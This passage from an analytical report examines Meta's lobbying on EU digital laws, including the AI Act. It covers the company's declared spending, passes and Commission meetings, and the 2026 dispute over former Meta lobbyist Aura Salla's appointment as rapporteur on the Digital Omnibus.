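DOT Europe (2021) supported the risk-based approach in September 2021. It wanted a definition of AI that excluded purely statistical systems, a high-risk category limited to dangerous and harmful uses, and changes to "impractical requirements for training data". DIGITALEUROPE (2021) had welcomed the proposal a month earlier. In the later debate on general-purpose AI, DIGITALEUROPE asked for freedom to settle responsibilities by contract. BusinessEurope said in the same debate that broad regulation "defies the logic" of the risk-based approach.

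The Council moved closer to industry's position on several of these points. It narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2022) describes the Council's text as broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's. The table compares the main requests with the Council's text.

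| Request | Who made it | Council text, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A precise definition of AI | Facebook, on the White Paper | Narrower than in the proposal |
| No purely statistical systems in the definition | DOT Europe | Statistical methods removed |
| A tightly drawn high-risk category | Facebook; DOT Europe | A listed system escapes if its output is purely accessory to a decision |
| Self-assessment | Facebook | Kept for most listed systems, as in the proposal |
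| More realistic rules on training data | DOT Europe | Data must be free of errors only as far as possible |
| Clearer roles for the companies involved | Open Loop; DOT Europe | New rules on when another company takes over a provider's duties |
| More guidance | Open Loop | The Commission may issue guidelines |

Facebook fared better on the AI Act than on the DMA, since nearly every request has some counterpart in the text. This is probably because the DMA was aimed at a handful of firms, while thousands of smaller companies and several governments also wanted what Facebook asked for on AI. Open Loop can hardly have caused the changes in the last two rows, because its results appeared only weeks before the Council adopted its position. The Parliament had more time to consider them.

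### Salla on AI

No public statement by Salla about AI or the AI Act from her years at Meta appears in general web searches, on LobbyFacts, in Schyns's report or on Bruegel's page about her. The only item there that mentions AI is a podcast from January 2025, when she was already an MEP. She may well have spoken on the subject, and newspaper archives, the Finnish press, social media or recordings of events may hold a record of it. Clegg's requests and the Open Loop recommendations can't be taken as her views.

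Schyns names Salla once, as an example of the revolving door between public office and lobbying. The evidence is an email titled "MEETING agreed between Aura Salla and WS", meaning Werner Stengg, a member of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's cabinet. The email shows that she had contact with the Commission, but its title does not state the subject of the meeting. LobbyFacts lists an online meeting between Meta and Stengg on 7 June 2022 about AI, the DSA, the DMA and the financing of telecoms networks, but does not name Meta's representatives. Salla did not respond to Schyns's request for comment.

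### After her departure

Other people made Meta's best-known arguments about the AI Act, after Salla had left. Meta gave its first Llama language model to researchers in February 2023, two months before her departure, and later made open models a main theme of its lobbying. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan called the planned code of practice for general-purpose AI "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of hurdles for "Western open-source AI models", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). That July he announced that Meta would not sign the final code, which is voluntary, because it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews reported. By February 2026 Meta wanted the Act itself paused and rethought, according to The Irish Times (2026). Clegg's 2020 post had been much friendlier to EU regulation.

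The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package on 13 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* noted in mid-2026 that the transparency duties for generative AI were still due to apply from 2 August.

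## The lobbying record and the later dispute over it

By 2023, Meta was declaring higher spending on EU lobbying than any other company. The figures come from the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbying organisations, in which companies estimate their own costs and staff for their last completed financial year. LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, a copy of Meta's entry as it stood on 11 May 2024, gives the costs and staff for 2023 and the dates of every pass to the European Parliament. The earlier figures come from The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023) and LobbyControl's *overview lobby expenses*, a table from December 2023.

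| Year | Declared spending | Lobbyists (full-time equivalent) | Passes valid on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €5.75 million (probable year) | no figure | 4 |
| 2021 | no figure | no figure | 5 |
| 2022 | €8.0–8.99 million (probable year) | 17.05 (probable year) | 11 |
| 2023 | €9.0–9.99 million | 18.45 (possibly 2022) | 8 |

The Next Web assigns the €5.75 million to 2021 and the €8 million to 2023. But it published the figures in September 2023, before Meta could have declared its costs for that year. The two sums probably cover 2020 and 2022.

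Companies report their lobbying costs as a range, and LobbyControl always uses the lowest figure in that range. The increase from 2022 to 2023 could therefore be anything from almost nothing to almost €2 million.

According to a note in the entry, the staff figure for 2023 refers to people employed in 2022. The figure rose from about 17 to 18.45 between December 2023 and May 2024, so Meta probably updated it and forgot to change the note. The 18.45 figure represents 41 people, 10 of whom lobbied full time. Meta leaves out anyone who spends 5% or less of their time on lobbying.

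Meta's lobbying spending grew faster than the technology industry's. In a study reported by The Next Web, Corporate Europe Observatory put the industry's total at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, a rise of 16.5%. Meta's spending rose by 39% over the same period, increasing its share of the total from about 6% to 7%. It still spent less than half as much in Brussels as in the United States, where LobbyControl lists its spending at about $19 million.

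### Passes to the Parliament

A pass lets a lobbyist enter the Parliament's buildings without a separate invitation for each visit. The number of passes varied widely between the year-end counts. All four of Facebook's passes ended on 1 March 2021, and the company then had none for more than a week and only one until June. Meta's passes peaked at 13, from 31 January to 18 February 2023. The rise may be due as much to the end of the pandemic as to the AI Act, which MEPs were working on at the time. During the pandemic, most of the company's meetings with the Commission took place by video.

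The list shows one pass for Salla, valid from 19 February 2022 to 18 February 2023. It began 21 months after she took the job and a month after the Parliament had adopted its position on the DSA. Before then, she could still have met MEPs online, outside the building or as a visitor.

### Meetings with the Commission

LobbyFacts has 62 entries for meetings between Meta and senior Commission officials from 18 May 2020, Salla's first day, to the end of April 2023. Two are duplicates. Of the remaining 60, ten name the DSA, the DMA or AI. An entry can name more than one subject. The table compares this period with the rest of 2023, after Salla had left.

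| Subject named | May 2020 – April 2023 (60 entries) | May – December 2023 (15 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 7 | 3 |
| DMA | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 2 | 6 |
| Any of these three | 10 | 9 |
| Disinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Data protection or data transfers | 13 | 1 |

Ten is a minimum, because another eight entries with vaguer descriptions, such as "Digital files" or "Digital platform regulation", probably concerned the DSA or the DMA at least in part. Even a precise description can be incomplete. The entry for 11 October 2021 mentions only AI research in Europe, but Facebook also discussed the AI Act at that meeting.

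AI came up in two meetings during Salla's three years and in six during the seven months from June 2023. The timing of the AI Act explains the increase better than her departure does, since the trilogues took place in those seven months. ChatGPT had also made AI a much bigger subject by then.

The Commission publishes the names of its own participants but usually not the company's. No meeting description mentions Salla, though a few name someone else: Nick Clegg in May 2021; Helle Thorning-Schmidt, co-chair of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, in April 2022; and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, in June 2022.

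This matters most for disinformation, which had been part of Salla's work at the Commission. Her one-year ban on lobbying the Commission about such subjects ended in February or May 2021. Facebook had four meetings that touched on disinformation between July 2020 and February 2021, three of them with Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová. If Salla took part in any of them, she may have broken the ban, but the entries don't show whether she attended, and nobody has produced evidence that she did.

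The list also covers only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general. The officials who wrote most of the DSA and the DMA ranked lower, and the Commission did not routinely publish their meetings with lobbyists. The list doesn't include contacts with MEPs or national governments either. But some entries were hardly lobbying, such as a livestreamed debate with Breton on the day Salla started.

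### The people and organisations Meta paid

Meta's Brussels staff often came from the public sector. On 8 September 2022, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl downloaded the names of everyone who held or had ever held a pass for the company. They found that 71% had worked for an EU or national public body, compared with 79% for Google. LobbyFacts lists 21 current and former pass holders for Meta up to that date, so 71% would be 15 people.

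The count includes people who left before Salla arrived and anyone who had spent at least two months in a public job, even as an intern. A former trainee has far less to offer a lobbying team than a former adviser to the Commission president's think tank. A more useful figure is 13, the number of cases at Google and Meta combined, including Salla's, in which someone had moved from public office within two years.

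Meta also declared payments to 14 outside consultancies and law firms for 2023, worth between €1.2 million and €1.9 million in total. The largest, €400,000 to €499,999, went to Trilligent Belgium. Salla worked at Meta for only the first four months of that year, and the entry does not link any payment to a particular law.

Meta's list of memberships and sponsorships for the same year has nearly 60 names. Many are trade associations, but it also includes three Brussels think tanks: Bruegel, the Centre for European Policy Studies and the European Policy Centre. Bruegel had hosted the September 2021 panel at which Salla spoke about industrial policy. The Transatlantic Policy Network, also on the list, organised a round table on the metaverse with Clegg in December 2022, and a member of Commission Vice-President Frans Timmermans's cabinet attended. Membership gives a company access to such events,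 but it does not show that the company decides the organisation's positions.

The list also includes SME Connect, a network for small and medium-sized businesses. Small firms depend on Facebook for advertising, so they may share some of Meta's interests. But a legislator who hears from such a group would want to know that Meta supports it, and the register entry is one of the few places to find out.

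In November 2021 Alexandra Geese, one of the MEPs negotiating the DSA, called the lobbying "extremely intense". In *Big Tech tries to soften the blow of Europe's looming crackdown* (Carpenter, 2021), she said that Clegg had invited her to dinner and that Google's head of government affairs had approached her at her office. Carpenter observed that the pressure wasn't working on her, since she had just called for regulating the platforms' whole business model. Her account, which doesn't mention Salla, suggests that Meta sent its most senior executives to the MEPs who mattered most.

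### The appointment of February 2026

Geese was also among the first to object when Salla entered the European Parliament in 2024 and became a substitute member of the internal market committee, which had handled all three laws. Geese told Armangau and Vasques that she wondered whether Salla would serve the interests of European citizens or "those of her former employer". The question became more pressing on 11 February 2026, when it emerged that Salla would be the industry committee's rapporteur on the Digital Omnibus.

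The Commission had proposed this package in November 2025 to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. It would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers cookies and the confidentiality of communications. It would not amend the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act, which has a separate omnibus. But it would change two laws that the EU negotiated and adopted while Salla was at Meta, repealing the Data Governance Act on data sharing and amending the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity.

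The overlap with Meta's interests is large. Meta's register entry lists both of these laws and the GDPR among the files the company lobbied on. A change to the GDPR could also affect the DMA, because the DMA's rule on combining personal data relies on the GDPR's definition of consent.

On 25 February, seven organisations asked the committee to withdraw the appointment. They included Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the groups behind LobbyFacts. The letter, published by Transparency International EU, contains several claims about Salla that can be checked against the record.

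The letter's claim that she "extensively lobbied the EU" on privacy rules for Meta is probably true, but the letter gives no example. Data protection or data transfers came up in 13 of the 60 Commission meetings during her tenure, and she ran the team responsible for relations with the EU institutions. She spoke publicly about the importance of data transfers at Bruegel in 2021. No published record shows how often she personally raised privacy rules with officials or MEPs.

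**She was responsible for the whole lobbying team, and many of her colleagues still lobby MEPs.** Her title supports the first claim for Brussels. On the second claim, seven people held passes for Meta in May 2024, and six of them had also held one while Salla was there. Some may have left by the time of the letter, almost two years later.

Salla has met Meta since becoming an MEP. The letter lists two meetings, in September 2024 and January 2025. MEPs often meet companies, and both meetings took place more than a year before she became rapporteur. But they show that her connection with Meta continued after she left the company.

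**Salla did not declare her work at Meta as a potential conflict of interest.** Rapporteurs must sign a form stating whether they are aware of a conflict. Salla's *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* (2026), dated 12 February, does not mention Meta. MEPs judge for themselves what counts as a conflict, and she had left the company almost three years earlier. Her public biographies also mention the job. But the declaration exists so that a committee can consider such connections, and she could easily have mentioned this one.

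The letter also alleges that Salla had failed to declare shares in a defence company, which she sold in April 2025 after the news site Follow the Money reported on them. In her answer to the letter, she denied any bias and said she had filed her transparency declarations correctly, according to Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026). The shares have nothing to do with Meta, but if the allegation is right, her declarations had not always been complete.

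Salla told The Brussels Times for its article *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules* that she was "honoured" by the appointment and wanted rules that were "clear, workable and support Europe's competitiveness" while protecting people's rights. Her political group, the European People's Party (EPP), declined to comment, and Meta did not answer the newspaper's questions.

Other committee members disagreed about her. Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green, called it "unacceptable" to put a former Meta lobbyist in charge of privacy rules that Meta had spent years fighting. Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian centrist and the committee's vice-chair, thought her knowledge of the platforms' strategies could be an asset, since "poachers make the best gamekeepers". He still wanted "extra vigilance" and said it was up to Salla to prove she was acting in the general interest.

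Verougstraete's argument is reasonable for a law meant to restrain the platforms. It is weaker for the Omnibus, which loosens rules that apply to them, because the public then needs someone who will resist the companies' requests more than someone who can anticipate them. His point that other MEPs would debate and amend the text is stronger. Salla also shares the file with a second chief negotiator, according to Rämö, and the civil liberties committee is jointly responsible for it.

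### What Salla has said since

Salla's public remarks about her old employer became much harsher in the months after the letter. At an event in Brussels on 5 May 2026, she said that Europe needed to "get rid of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta on this continent" and build up its own companies, Gript reported. She said the American companies were "fooling around with us" over the DSA and other rules, and that Europe should be "much more brutal" towards the United States.

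In the interview with Rämö two months later, Salla said that if Meta left Europe, mainly social media influencers would miss it. She contrasted an American habit of taking risks and apologising later with a European habit of trying to remove risks by law. Rämö noted that Salla's job once again involved persuading people that too much digital regulation does harm, though now from a different point of view.

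A friend of Meta would be unlikely to say these things, but Salla said them after the campaign against her, when she had good reason to show her distance from the company. They also don't answer the critics' main worry, because someone can want European companies to replace Meta and still support changes to the GDPR that help Meta in the meantime. The text she negotiates is better evidence on that question than her speeches are.

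### The outcome by December 2026

Salla kept the file, and on 1 July 2026 the EPP held a hearing on the package on behalf of her and fellow MEP Oliver Schenk, as announced in the EPP Group's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). At about the same time, the industry and civil liberties committees published their draft report. The Advertising Information Group, a trade group, described the draft in its *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) as backing simplification while trying to preserve strong privacy safeguards. Salla's critics had predicted otherwise, though the draft came from two committees and she was not solely responsible for it.

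MEPs then proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy. The privacy group noyb graded the amendments in October, and its *Ranking* placed the EPP last among the political groups for its effect on privacy. The grades reflect noyb's view of what weakens privacy, and a score for the whole group is weak evidence of Salla's part in the result.

National governments agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's negotiations were paused because of disagreements inside the EPP, Salla's group. By early December there was no public report that the committee had replaced her.
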